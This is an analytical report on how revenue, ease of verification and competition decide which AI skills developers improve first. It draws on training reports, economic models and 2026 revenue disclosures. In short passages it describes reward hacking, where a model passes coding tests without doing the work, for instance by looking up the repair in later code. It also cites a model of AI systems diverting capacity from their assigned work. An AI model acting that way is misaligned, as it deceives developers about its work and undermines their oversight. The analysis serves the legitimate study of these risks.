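# Commercial incentives and the order in which AI capabilities improve

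## How developers choose what a model gets better at

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models, which are programs that learn from text. A new model is usually much better than its predecessor at some skills and only slightly better at others, partly because of what the company chose to train on and measure. The companies also need revenue, and most of their revenue growth comes from business customers, who pay mainly for coding and office work. The link between revenue and improvement is a matter of ordinary product strategy for most skills, but it is a safety matter for the few that can help someone do serious damage.

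Suppose a company trains a model to repair business software such as invoicing systems and stock databases. Customers pay for this. When the company tests the finished model, it discovers that the model has also become better at finding security flaws, including flaws in other people's software. Did market demand cause this improvement, even though no customer asked for it?

One possible explanation is that those customers led the company to train more on code, and the model learned to find flaws as it learned to fix them. But the company might have trained on code regardless of who was paying, because code is unusually easy to train on. Or the model may have improved at most things, including security. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of how a model is made and where in that process people make decisions.

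### Where the decisions fall

The largest American developers publish little about how they train their models. The fullest public accounts come from companies that release their models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and from companies that build on those releases. *GLM-5* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes every stage of training in order.

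In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text (27 trillion tokens for GLM-5). GLM-5's developers shaped this stage by putting code and reasoning early in the run and building filters to find good samples of less common programming languages. A second stage, mid-training, continues the same kind of learning on narrower material. The developers added about ten million pairs, each containing a bug report or feature request and a proposed code change, so the model had seen many examples of software repair before anyone gave it a task.

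Post-training then shapes particular skills and behaviour. It starts with worked examples for the model to imitate, and moves on to reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described RL on automatically checkable tasks as the major new training stage of 2025, in a review that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his weblog. GLM-5 went through three rounds of RL:

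- a reasoning round, with mathematics, science, code and tool-assisted problems in roughly equal shares;
- an agent round, in which the model acts over many steps to fix software, operate a computer's command line or search the web;
- a general round for accuracy, tone and the quality of writing and other everyday answers.

During the agent round, a scheduling program controls what share of the model's attempts goes to each kind of task. Few training settings reflect a developer's priorities so directly. The team also found that training for one aim after another can erode skills the model already had, so they added a final stage in which the model relearns those skills from its own earlier versions.

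The commercial side of these choices is easier to see at Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor took an existing open model, Kimi K2.5, trained it further, mostly on code, and then ran RL only on coding tasks. It chose the mix of tasks to match what its users do most often. Its main evaluation, CursorBench, uses tasks from its own engineers' working sessions, and Cursor updates it as users' habits change.

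A team that watches a score tends to keep the changes that raise it, so an evaluation like this also becomes a target. The median CursorBench task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests of bug fixing. A team guided by CursorBench is likely to end up with a rather different model from a team guided by the public tests.

The remaining ways developers choose what a model gets better at are how they assign staff and computing time, which are the hardest for outsiders to see. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, gathered the views of 18 people at AI developers and at the start-ups that supply them with training tasks. These people said that good tasks were scarce, and that the main difficulty was managing the people who write them and checking their work. Without good tasks, much of the computing time spent on RL is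 wasted. A developer that assigns its best people to spreadsheet tasks is therefore also choosing not to use them to improve other capabilities.

### One coding task, from prompt to weight update

Suppose an invoicing program charges tax twice whenever a customer returns part of an order. To train a model on this bug, a developer needs an RL environment, which is a simulated workplace or codebase where the model can act and a grader can score the result. *Agent-RLVR* (2025), a paper on training software agents, describes the usual parts. The prompt is the text of the bug report. A container holds an isolated copy of the program and everything needed to run it. Some tests fail now and should pass once the model has fixed the bug. Others pass now and should still pass afterward, which checks that the fix hasn't broken something else, such as discounts. The GLM-5 team built more than 10,000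 environments like this from real bug reports and code changes.

The model reads the report, opens files, edits some of them, runs the program and stops. The grader then runs the tests. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a scheme for another coding model in which the score is 1 if the repair passes every test and 0 otherwise.

A single score is not much to learn from, so the developer has the model attempt the same task many times and compares the attempts. In GLM-5's agent training, each attempt counts according to

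$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r},$$

where $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the average score of the group. If 4 attempts out of 32 succeed, the average is 0.125, so each success counts for +0.875 and each failure for −0.125. The update makes the tokens in the successful attempts slightly more likely and the tokens in the failures slightly less likely. Only text that the model produced enters the calculation; the program's own output does not.

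If all 32 attempts fail, or all succeed, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is why several of the people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, and why one suggestion was to discard a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

Code suits this procedure because, as the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) points out, a computer can get feedback on software by running it, and the result is the same every time. A task is verifiable when a grader can check its result reliably and with little effort. Fixing a bug that has good tests comes close to this ideal, but tests give an elegant repair and an ugly one the same score if both pass. *SWE-RM* (2025) tries to remedy this with a second model trained to give finer scores. Models also find ways to pass the tests without doing the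 work, which developers call reward hacking, for instance by looking up the repair in a later version of the same code.

Cursor adds further rewards for coding style and communication, and a penalty for spending too long on easy requests. These have little to do with whether the code is correct. Cursor includes them because it wants customers to like using the product, so commercial judgement affects the grading as well as the choice of tasks.

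None of this teaches the model much about tax. Training on thousands of tasks presumably reinforces skills that work across many of them, such as reading unfamiliar code, tracing an odd input through it, and running the program to test a guess. People use much the same skills to find security flaws. Spillover is improvement in one skill caused by training aimed at another, and its size seems to depend on which skill is trained. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other skills.

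A developer can also train security skills directly by changing the task slightly. The grader then checks whether the model has found an input that crashes the program, instead of whether the refund is correct. This check is about as easy to run. People outside the company can't tell whether a gain in security skill came from spillover or from tasks like this one.

### Who the demand comes from

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes four markets for AI in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026): business, consumer, government and internal. These markets give developers reasons to train different capabilities. A business may pay for a long task that ends in a correct spreadsheet, while a consumer may mostly want quick, pleasant answers. A government may want cyber capabilities for defence or attack. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be the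 more cautious buyers, which would give developers a commercial reason to work on reliability too.

CNAS uses "internal" to mean uses that earn money indirectly, such as better ad targeting. The word also covers a developer's use of its own models to write its code and run its research, which matters more here. This use produces no sales, but it may shape training as strongly as any customer does, because the people who choose the training tasks also use the resulting model. Cursor's evaluation, drawn from its own engineers' work, is a mild example. A skill can therefore be in great demand without showing up in revenue figures.

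### Which skills bear on safety

From here on, a domain is safety-relevant if changes in what a model can do, or how it tends to behave, alter the chance of severe harm to many people. CNAS lists cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as dangers of misuse, and misalignment (a system acting against the intentions of its developers or users) as a separate kind of danger. Four domains follow from this list, with one addition.

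Cyber capabilities cover finding security flaws (vulnerability discovery) and turning them into working attacks (exploit development). Biology and chemistry matter because knowledge that helps to make a medicine can also help to make a weapon. Automated AI research means using models to build better models, which could speed up progress in every other domain and leave people less time to react. All of these capabilities are dual-use, meaning they have protective or productive uses as well as harmful ones. Safety properties such as honesty are dispositions, and having more of them is generally better.

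The domains have little in common commercially. Defenders pay for cyber skill, which, like code, is easy to grade. Biology also has wealthy customers, but the decisive check is often a laboratory experiment that takes weeks. The keenest customer for automated AI research is the developer. Almost every customer would like an honest model, but a grader that cannot establish the truth will sometimes reward an answer that merely sounds right. These differences in checking would matter little if revenue alone determined what developers improve.

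### Three explanations

According to the demand-led explanation, skills improve first where customers will pay for them. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) says this happens because developers build more environments for settings with high economic value, and many checkable tasks probably never enter training because too little money depends on them. If he is right, then among skills that are equally easy to check, those with paying customers should improve faster. If checkable skills that nobody buys improved just as fast, that would count against the explanation.

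According to the feasibility-led explanation, skills improve first where data are plentiful and a machine can check the answers. The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a strong version of this argument in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" states that the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His criteria are that people agree on what a good answer is, checking is quick, many answers can be checked at once, the score tracks real quality, and answers can be ranked by degree, with no mention of price. Rapid progress on a checkable skill with no commercial value, while a valuable but hard-to-check skill such as judging a business plan lagged, would support Wei's view. Evidence against it would be a hard-to-check skill that caught up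 with code once enough customers wanted it.

Another explanation is that most skills improve together as models become more capable overall, whatever the developer aims at. In the review that Willison quotes, Karpathy observed that models trained on checkable puzzles learn to break problems into intermediate steps. That habit should help with almost any task, which makes the explanation plausible. A skill that improved in step with the rest, though nobody trained for it or sold it, would be strong evidence for general progress. Two models of similar overall ability with a large gap in one skill would be evidence against it if the gap matched a difference in training. Chess may be such a case. The summary of Karpathy's talk, which a language model drafted and he published, suggests that OpenAI's GPT-4 may have improved at chess because its training data contained much more chess.

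Spillover, in which training for one skill also improves another, is hard to attribute to either customer demand or general progress. If training on software repair improves security skill and little else, general progress is the wrong explanation, but nobody was paying for security either. Demand then explains the gain only indirectly, because customers paid for software repair and the training for it also improved security. Revenue may also speed up improvement without affecting the order in which skills arrive, since it pays for computing power that may improve every skill at once.

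Most of the evidence is about coding, where the explanations are hardest to tell apart because they all predict fast progress. Coding is lucrative, it is easy to check, and developers need it for their own work. In an April 2026 comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy gave both of the first two reasons for models' large gains in restructuring code and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. He said that the rewards are checkable and that the work is worth more to business customers, so the largest part of the team works on it. A founder whom Barber and Denain quote also combined the two, saying that developers look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable".

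Commercial demand and ease of training also affect each other. Wei notes that work done in advance, such as writing thorough tests for a programming problem, can make a task easier to check. Developers are more willing to pay for that work where they expect sales. Customers also buy what already works, so a skill that improved because it was easy to train can later become a large business, and revenue then looks like the cause of the earlier improvement. More useful evidence comes from cases where the causes can be separated, such as competition mathematics, which is easy to check but has few buyers, or a comparison of two otherwise similar models of which only one was trained on cyber tasks.

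## What economic theory predicts about where effort goes

Economists have long studied why inventors work on some problems and neglect others. Their theories treat research effort as scarce, which it is for AI developers too. Most of these theories are about factories, medicines and employment contracts, so they need some adapting before they can predict which skills a developer will improve first.

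### Where profits draw inventors

In 1932 the economist John Hicks argued that when an input such as labour or land becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. Historians later used the idea to explain why countries industrialised differently, as Acemoglu recounts in *Distorted Innovation* (2023). Habakkuk traced nineteenth-century American technology to a shortage of skilled labour, and Allen suggested that Britain industrialised first because its wages were higher than those elsewhere in Europe or in China. By the same reasoning, the high pay of software engineers creates an incentive to automate their work.

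But an invention that saves a lot of money for a dozen people is not much of a business. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, analysed the price of what workers produce together with the size of the market. Imagine that programmers and accountants each use specialised tools, and that whoever invents a new tool is its only seller. Workers in occupation $j$ buy more of a tool until one more would cost as much as it brings in, which gives

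$$x_j = L_j\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\,p_j}{\chi}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Here $x_j$ is the quantity of the tool that they buy, $L_j$ is the number of workers, $p_j$ is the price of what they produce and $\chi$ is the price of the tool. The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the share of income that goes to the workers and not to the tools. If all tools cost the same to make and sell at the same price, the inventor's profit $\pi_j$ rises in proportion to the quantity sold. The relative profitability of inventing for occupation 1 and occupation 2 is then

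$$\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{1/\beta}\times\frac{L_1}{L_2}.$$

The term with the prices is the price effect, which means that a tool earns more if it helps produce something that sells for a high price. The term with the numbers of workers is the market-size effect. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.5, that programmers' output sells for twice as much as accountants', and that there are half as many programmers as accountants. The price effect is $2^2 = 4$ and the market-size effect is 0.5. Their product is 2, so a new tool for programmers earns twice as much as one for accountants.

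Inventors have more to gain from tools that many workers can use and from tools for producing expensive output. These two incentives tend to conflict, because output that few people can produce is usually expensive. Which incentive is stronger depends on how easily buyers can replace one kind of work with the other. If they can do so easily, an increase in the number of programmers hardly lowers the price of software, and the larger market for programming tools attracts more invention. If they can't, the price falls so far that inventors turn to tools for the scarcer occupation.

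Neither effect has anything to do with how hard the research is. Acemoglu's 2023 version of the model brings this in through a separate equation for the number of new tools, $N_j$:

$$N_j = \eta_j\, S_j^{\,\delta/(1-\delta)}\, S_j.$$

$S_j$ is the number of scientists working on tools for occupation $j$, and $\eta_j$ measures how productive research in that area is. The parameter $\delta$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, measures how much scientists in the same area help one another. Doubling the number of scientists doubles the number of tools they invent if $\delta$ is 0, and quadruples it if $\delta$ is 0.5.

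A scientist choosing where to work considers both the profit from each tool and the number of tools she can expect to invent. Suppose that an improvement in office skills earns 3 and one in coding earns 2, but that researchers make progress twice as fast in coding. The same effort then earns 4 in coding and 3 in office skills, so researchers choose coding even though customers would pay more for an improvement in office skills. The theory therefore combines the demand-led and feasibility-led explanations. Effort depends on demand multiplied by ease, so a skill with very little of either gets little effort.

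In the dynamic version of the model, past advances in an area also make further advances there easier, so an early lead can outlast its original cause. If developers first improved coding because code was easy to check, they would by now have staff, tools and environments that make the next improvement easier, regardless of what customers want. This simple model leaves out the general-progress explanation, because in the model, scientists' work on tools for one occupation does nothing to improve tools for the other.

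In medicine, researchers can isolate the effect of demand on innovation. An ageing population changes how many people need a given drug without making the drug easier to invent, and several studies that Acemoglu reviews examine how such changes affect medical innovation. He finds that the evidence from health care, energy, agriculture and automation is broadly consistent with the framework. It is harder to think of an event that changed demand for one AI skill without changing how easy that skill was to train.

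Sales can also rise suddenly as capability improves. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models a worker who uses an AI tool only when it raises her output after accounting for the time she spends supervising it. Near the point where the tool becomes worth using, a small gain in capability leads many more workers to adopt it. A developer could therefore see coding revenue jump after a modest improvement that it made for some other reason. In the same model, help is most valuable on the task where getting a little more done would raise the worker's output most, which may not be the task that takes most of her time. How often customers do a task is therefore an imperfect measure of what they would pay to improve it.

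### When profit and public benefit differ

Acemoglu's later paper asks whether the market gets the direction of innovation right. He takes a middle position. Competing firms are the best at trying out new methods, and governments have often failed when they tried to pick winners, but private returns can still push innovation systematically away from what would be best for society. He gives five reasons:

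- Some technologies harm or benefit people who are neither buyers nor sellers, an effect that economists call an externality. Carbon emissions are the standard case.
- Firms earn a higher markup (the gap between price and cost) on some products. Treatments for late-stage illness seem to have higher markups than prevention. The melanoma drug Yervoy cost $120,000 for four doses and extended life by about four months.
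- Researchers find some goals more exciting or better for their reputations. Acemoglu suggests that AI researchers' wish to match human performance has drawn effort towards automation and away from tools that help people work.
- Society may care about who gains and who loses, while an inventor need not.
- Firms may fail to coordinate on a better technology, or too many of them may pursue the same one.

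Acemoglu focuses on externalities and markups because they can be measured. He combines rough figures for both with data on automation, health care and energy, and concludes that the distortions may be substantial. He calls this evidence suggestive, and it includes no estimate for the skills of language models.

One of his examples resembles the problem of dual-use capabilities. The same advances in chemistry, chiefly by Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch, made possible both synthetic fertiliser and the large-scale production of more powerful explosives. A firm that sold fertiliser had no commercial reason to consider the people whom the explosives killed. Likewise, a developer that sells vulnerability discovery to defenders does not bear most of the harm when someone uses the same skill to break into a hospital. But it also doesn't collect the full benefit when a repair protects millions of people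 who never paid for the model. Predicting whether the market will produce too much cyber skill or too little requires estimates of both this harm and this uncollected benefit. The theory more clearly predicts that developers will have too little commercial reason to work on honesty, because much of the benefit goes to people other than the customer.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI systems that divert capacity from the work firms give them. In its model, market prices can discourage this diversion, but less effectively when many firms face a common risk. Private and social returns to investment in AI can then differ, and whether more AI capacity leaves people better off depends partly on which sector gets it. The result is theoretical, and the paper leaves estimating the model on real data to future work.

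### Measured and unmeasured work

Prices direct effort only towards what a buyer can observe. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied cases where an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder at the basic skills in the test, but they might also spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her class the answers, which is similar to reward hacking in AI systems.

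Suppose that a teacher divides her effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer can't. The best reward $\alpha$ for each unit of measured performance is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,\dfrac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - \dfrac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right)}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The $C$ terms describe how the teacher's cost of effort rises as she does more of either task. The important term is the ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$, which is the amount of unmeasured work she gives up for each extra unit of measured work. In the denominator, $r$ is her dislike of risk and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of chance in the test scores. Together they lower the reward, because a noisy measure makes part of her pay depend on chance.

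If both of a teacher's tasks are worth 10 and chance does not affect test scores, the best reward for scores depends only on the ratio of time lost from her other work to time added to test preparation. When an extra hour of preparation takes half an hour from her other work, the best reward is $10 - 5 = 5$. If teaching the basics makes her other work easier, so that the ratio is −0.5, the best reward rises to 15. Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which the employer should offer no bonus. A builder's attention to detail cannot be measured, but the job is worthless without it. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead the builder to neglect the detail, so a fixed fee is better.

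In AI development, staff attention and computing time correspond roughly to the teacher's hours, and benchmark scores or sales correspond to the test results. The sign of the ratio then depends on how training for one task affects performance on another. Tasks compete when training for one makes the model worse at another, as the GLM-5 team found, and spillover occurs when it makes the model better.

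The multitask result predicts that developers will put too much effort into skills they can score, which gives the feasibility-led explanation some support from outside machine learning. But the result also applies to effort guided by revenue. A business customer can see whether a program runs, but is much less likely to notice that a model gives misleading answers in rare situations, or to learn that it would help an attacker elsewhere. Customers may care a lot about such properties and still not reward them, so a gap between coding and honesty would not prove that customers don't want honesty.

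Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that employers put easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, and offer strong incentives only in the first. For an AI developer, this would mean not judging the people who work on honesty by the scores that matter to the coding team. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also allows for people who do some good work without a reward, and staff at an AI company may care about safety for its own sake.

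### Competition across several skills

So far the developer has faced customers and a measuring problem, but no rivals. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model developers who divide investment among several skills to beat one another in head-to-head comparisons. With two developers, the payoff to developer 1 is

$$u_1 = \sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\theta_{1k}-\theta_{2k}) - c(x_1).$$

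The sum is over skills, and the weight $w_k$ is the importance of skill $k$ in the comparison. The two developers' levels of that skill are $\theta_{1k}$ and $\theta_{2k}$, and the function $\sigma$ turns the difference between them into a probability of winning. The cost of developer 1's total investment $x_1$ is $c(x_1)$. Each developer has a production function that gives the skill level resulting from a given investment.

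This example has two skills, labeled coding and writing for illustration, each with a weight of 0.5. If developer A invests $x$ in coding, it gets a skill of $\ln(1+x)$. The same investment in writing gives it a quarter as much skill. Developer B has the reverse strengths. Each unit of investment costs 1/18.

Suppose that A invests 1 in coding and nothing in writing, while B does the opposite. A's coding skill is $\ln 2$ and B's is 0, so A wins two thirds of the coding comparisons. It wins one third of the writing comparisons, and half overall. Would A gain by changing its plan? A little more investment in coding adds to its win rate at a rate of

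$$0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{9} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{18},$$

where 2/9 is the slope of the win probability at this gap and 1/2 is the slope of A's skill curve at an investment of 1. This exactly equals the cost, so A has no reason to invest more or less. The first bit of investment in writing would add

$$0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{9} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{36},$$

which is half of what it costs. A therefore stays out of writing, and B stays out of coding for the same reason. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither can do better by changing only its own plan. Both win half the time, as they would if neither had spent anything.

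Changing the numbers in this example shows why demand and ease are hard to tell apart. If the weight on writing falls from 0.5 to 0.25, as if customers cared half as much about it, B's investment in writing drops from 1 to about 0.12. If the weight stays at 0.5 but writing becomes half as easy for B to improve, the investment also drops to about 0.12. An outsider who saw only B's spending could not tell which change had happened. The resulting skill would differ, at about 0.11 in the first case and 0.06 in the second, but the outsider would need to know B's production function to interpret that.

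Specialisation in this model comes from comparative advantage: each developer is relatively better at improving a different skill. If developers have the same production function, there is an equilibrium in which they invest identically and produce models with the same profile of strengths. Raman and colleagues also prove that, under certain stability conditions, similar production functions lead to similar profiles. The large developers hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar methods, so similar profiles may be more realistic than specialisation for many skills.

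In another of the paper's examples, however, the two developers invest in entirely different inputs and still end up with nearly identical profiles, because one skill counts for more in the comparison and each developer finds its own way to improve it. Whoever sets the weights can therefore influence what developers work on. Raman and colleagues discuss evaluators, but customers who spend more on one skill would have a similar effect.

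### Evidence from a public leaderboard

Raman and colleagues then looked for these patterns in data from LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's preferences between pairs of answers. Their data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Of the 28 categories, they used the eight that were available throughout: coding, mathematics, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, conversations with several turns, and English. Each model has a rating in each category, on the Elo scale used in chess.

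To see whether developers had distinct strengths, the researchers took each developer's best model and adjusted for its overall quality and each category's difficulty. They found no profile common to all developers, and pairs of developers were on average about as similar as in randomly shuffled data. But some developers did cluster together. Google and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and conversation and weaker in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI and Anthropic were stronger in instruction following and longer queries.

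In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the developer stayed above its expected level in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Such long runs would almost never occur by chance if quarters were independent, but the quarters are not independent, because a developer's best model often stays the same from one to the next. In the other 75 pairs, the developer moved from one side of its expected level to the other at least once. Overall specialisation rose at first and later fell.

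The researchers also examined 106 cases in which one of 12 developers replaced its best model. They compared the gain in each category with how far the old model had trailed the best rival there. A gap 10 points larger was associated with a gain 4.8 points larger. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers and stronger in 2026 than in 2025.

Part of this pattern can arise by chance. If an old model's rating is low through bad luck, the model will seem far behind and its successor will seem to have gained a lot. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, and measured the effect by splitting 116,257 votes at random and rating the same models twice. Chance alone produced about 1 point of false improvement for every 10 points of gap, too little to explain the 4.8.

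A more serious difficulty for the contest theory is that a stronger rival did not predict a better successor once they controlled for how good the old model was. Developers improved most where they were weak, whether or not a competitor had pulled ahead. This could be because the first gains in a neglected skill are the easiest, which fits the feasibility-led explanation better than the contest theory.

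Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. Use also became less concentrated on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. The effective number of developers in use there (a count that gives more weight to those with more traffic) rose 2.7-fold from January 2025 to August 2026. So developers became closer in overall performance but kept some differences in what they were good at. The general-progress explanation accounts for the narrowing more easily than for the lasting differences.

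Raman and colleagues do not claim to have shown that leaderboards cause any of this, since competition and development change together. Their model also leaves out revenue, which is different from win rate. A developer can please the voters on LM Arena and earn little from businesses. Models within 150 points of the leader did account for 70% of the use on OpenRouter, but that is only one part of the market. The eight categories also leave out office work and cyber skills, where the commercial and safety questions are most pressing.

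### When training for one skill improves another

In the two-developer example, investment in coding improves only coding. To see how much changes when investment in one skill also improves others, suppose a developer divides a training budget of 100 among coding, office work and cyber in proportion to payoffs of 60, 30 and 10. These payoffs are invented, not estimates of any company's revenue, and proportional division is a simplification, since in the contest model a weak skill can receive nothing.

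Cyber skill draws on the 10 spent on it directly, plus a share $s$ of the 60 spent on coding:

$$\text{cyber input} = 10 + 60s.$$

Now suppose the developer stops training on cyber tasks for safety reasons. If $s$ is 0.7, the input falls from 52 to 42, a loss of 19%. If $s$ is 0.1, it falls from 16 to 6, a loss of 63%.

The developer removes 10 units in both cases, but because returns diminish, cyber skill falls more when the total input is small. On the skill curve from the contest example, $\ln(1+x)$, it falls by about 0.2 when $s$ is 0.7 and by about 0.9 when $s$ is 0.1. The drop is smaller if the developer moves the 10 units to its other products in proportion to their payoffs. Coding then gets 66.7 units, and when $s$ is 0.7 the cyber input falls only to 46.7.

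The theory predicts that withholding cyber training makes a substantial difference only if the spillover from coding, $s$, is small. The theory doesn't give the value of $s$, which has to be estimated by comparing models trained with and without cyber tasks.

The value of $s$ also determines how growing demand for coding affects cyber skill. Suppose the payoff from coding doubles to 120 while the budget stays at 100. Coding now gets 75 and cyber gets 6.25. If $s$ is 0.1, the cyber input falls from 16 to about 14, because resources have moved to coding. If $s$ is 0.7, the input rises from 52 to about 59, even though the developer is spending less on cyber. With a spillover that large, a developer's models would get better at finding security flaws as it spent more on coding, even if it stopped training and selling cyber skill.

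## What customers pay for and what developers say they aim at

The last example used invented payoffs for coding, office work and cyber. Real ones are hard to find because AI companies usually report revenue by quarter or type of customer, and rarely by capability. Much better figures became available in October 2026, when Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public and had to disclose its finances.

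### How much the two companies earn

Press reports on AI revenue often give a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A fast-growing company's run rate is well above its revenue in any year so far. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had a run rate of $9 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, but its revenue for that year was $4.59 billion.

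The lower figure comes from Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. It took in another $16.96 billion in the third quarter.

OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes the figure to an unnamed person. *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026), from the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道, reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave the same figure in an interview, along with a run rate of about $50 billion. The revenue and run-rate figures are unaudited.

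The two companies' totals are not quite comparable. When a cloud provider such as Amazon resells Claude, Anthropic's family of models, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue. OpenAI counts only its own share of some resales, as the Russian article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains. Run rates depend even more on how they are calculated. An earlier estimate put OpenAI's at about $70 billion, and *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes the drop to $50 billion partly to a change in accounting.

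### Which customers the growth comes from

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to how much text the models process. Before the filing, an analyst interviewed for Lauricella's *How Anthropic makes money* put the business share at roughly 80%. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue.

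Much of the growth came from existing customers. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as approximately 900%, which means that these customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* suggests that these customers probably include rival developers training their own models on Claude's answers.

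OpenAI began with consumers and still has about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). But its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference that business revenue overtook consumer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026) reports that he also said the total revenue run rate rose by 70% during the quarter and the business part doubled.

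Brockman's statements are enough for a rough estimate of where the growth came from. Let the total run rate at the start of the quarter be 1 and the business part be $e$. By the end the total is 1.7 and the business part is $2e$. Business was the smaller part at the start and the larger part at the end, so

$$e < 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad 2e > 0.85,$$

which puts $e$ between 0.425 and 0.5. Business customers added $e$ to a total that grew by 0.7, so they supplied between 61% and 71% of the growth. Everything else, which was mostly consumer revenue, still grew by 40% to 48% in three months. OpenAI's growth therefore came mainly from businesses, but its consumer products were hardly standing still.

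### How much of it is coding

According to Futurum Group, Claude Code, an Anthropic product that writes and repairs software on a customer's computer, had a revenue run rate of over $2.5 billion in February 2026, when the whole company's was $14 billion. Claude Code's share was therefore about 18%, but coding's share is higher because customers also write software with Claude through other products. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes much of the company's growth to software writing and office work but doesn't separate the two.

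Dividing what customers pay for into coding and office work would be somewhat arbitrary. Around the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, Mike Krieger of Anthropic said in an interview posted on Dailymotion that the model produces Word, PowerPoint and Excel files with the same coding ability it uses to write programs. A bank that pays for a slide presentation is therefore buying office work that depends partly on coding skill.

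Investors offer more confident estimates of what businesses buy. MBI Deep Dives' *Frontier AI's Economic Engine* quotes the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as putting coding an order of magnitude ahead of the other leading business uses, customer support and search. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 American business decision-makers in November 2025 and estimated that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language models and 54% of the coding category.

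Both are weak evidence. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, and a company's share of the coding market doesn't show the size of that market. Market shares also go out of date quickly. At the start of 2026, Anthropic received three quarters of what a group of about 120,000 companies spent on the two developers' tools. By September the split was roughly even, according to an OpenRouter analysis that Mint cites.

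### The argument that markets steer the technology

Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease argue in their May 2026 CNAS report that the relative size of the business, consumer, government and internal markets will shape the course of AI. They reason that companies adjust their development plans to suit the customers they intend to serve, and that those that pick the more lucrative markets then earn more, gain market share and have more influence over the whole field.

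The second step can happen without anyone responding to demand. Suppose a developer is good at code only because its researchers find code easy to train on. If code sells, that developer grows faster than its rivals, and the field comes to resemble it. The largest companies would then be improving the most profitable skills even if none of them had chosen those skills for profit.

The markets also reward different products. According to CNAS, businesses pay relatively high prices for tools that raise productivity or cut costs. Revenue from consumers comes from small subscriptions and advertising, so developers serving this market try to attract as many users as possible and keep them engaged. Governments buy much the same products as businesses, apart from those for military and police use, and some foreign governments want systems they can control themselves.

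Gertz and Kilcrease base this on dozens of confidential interviews with developers, chip companies, business users, investors and officials, and on surveys and documents prepared for investors. These sources are good evidence about who is likely to pay, but much less direct evidence that a skill improved because someone would pay for it. Gertz and Kilcrease also say they are not making causal arguments about which market structures would be better or worse for national security.

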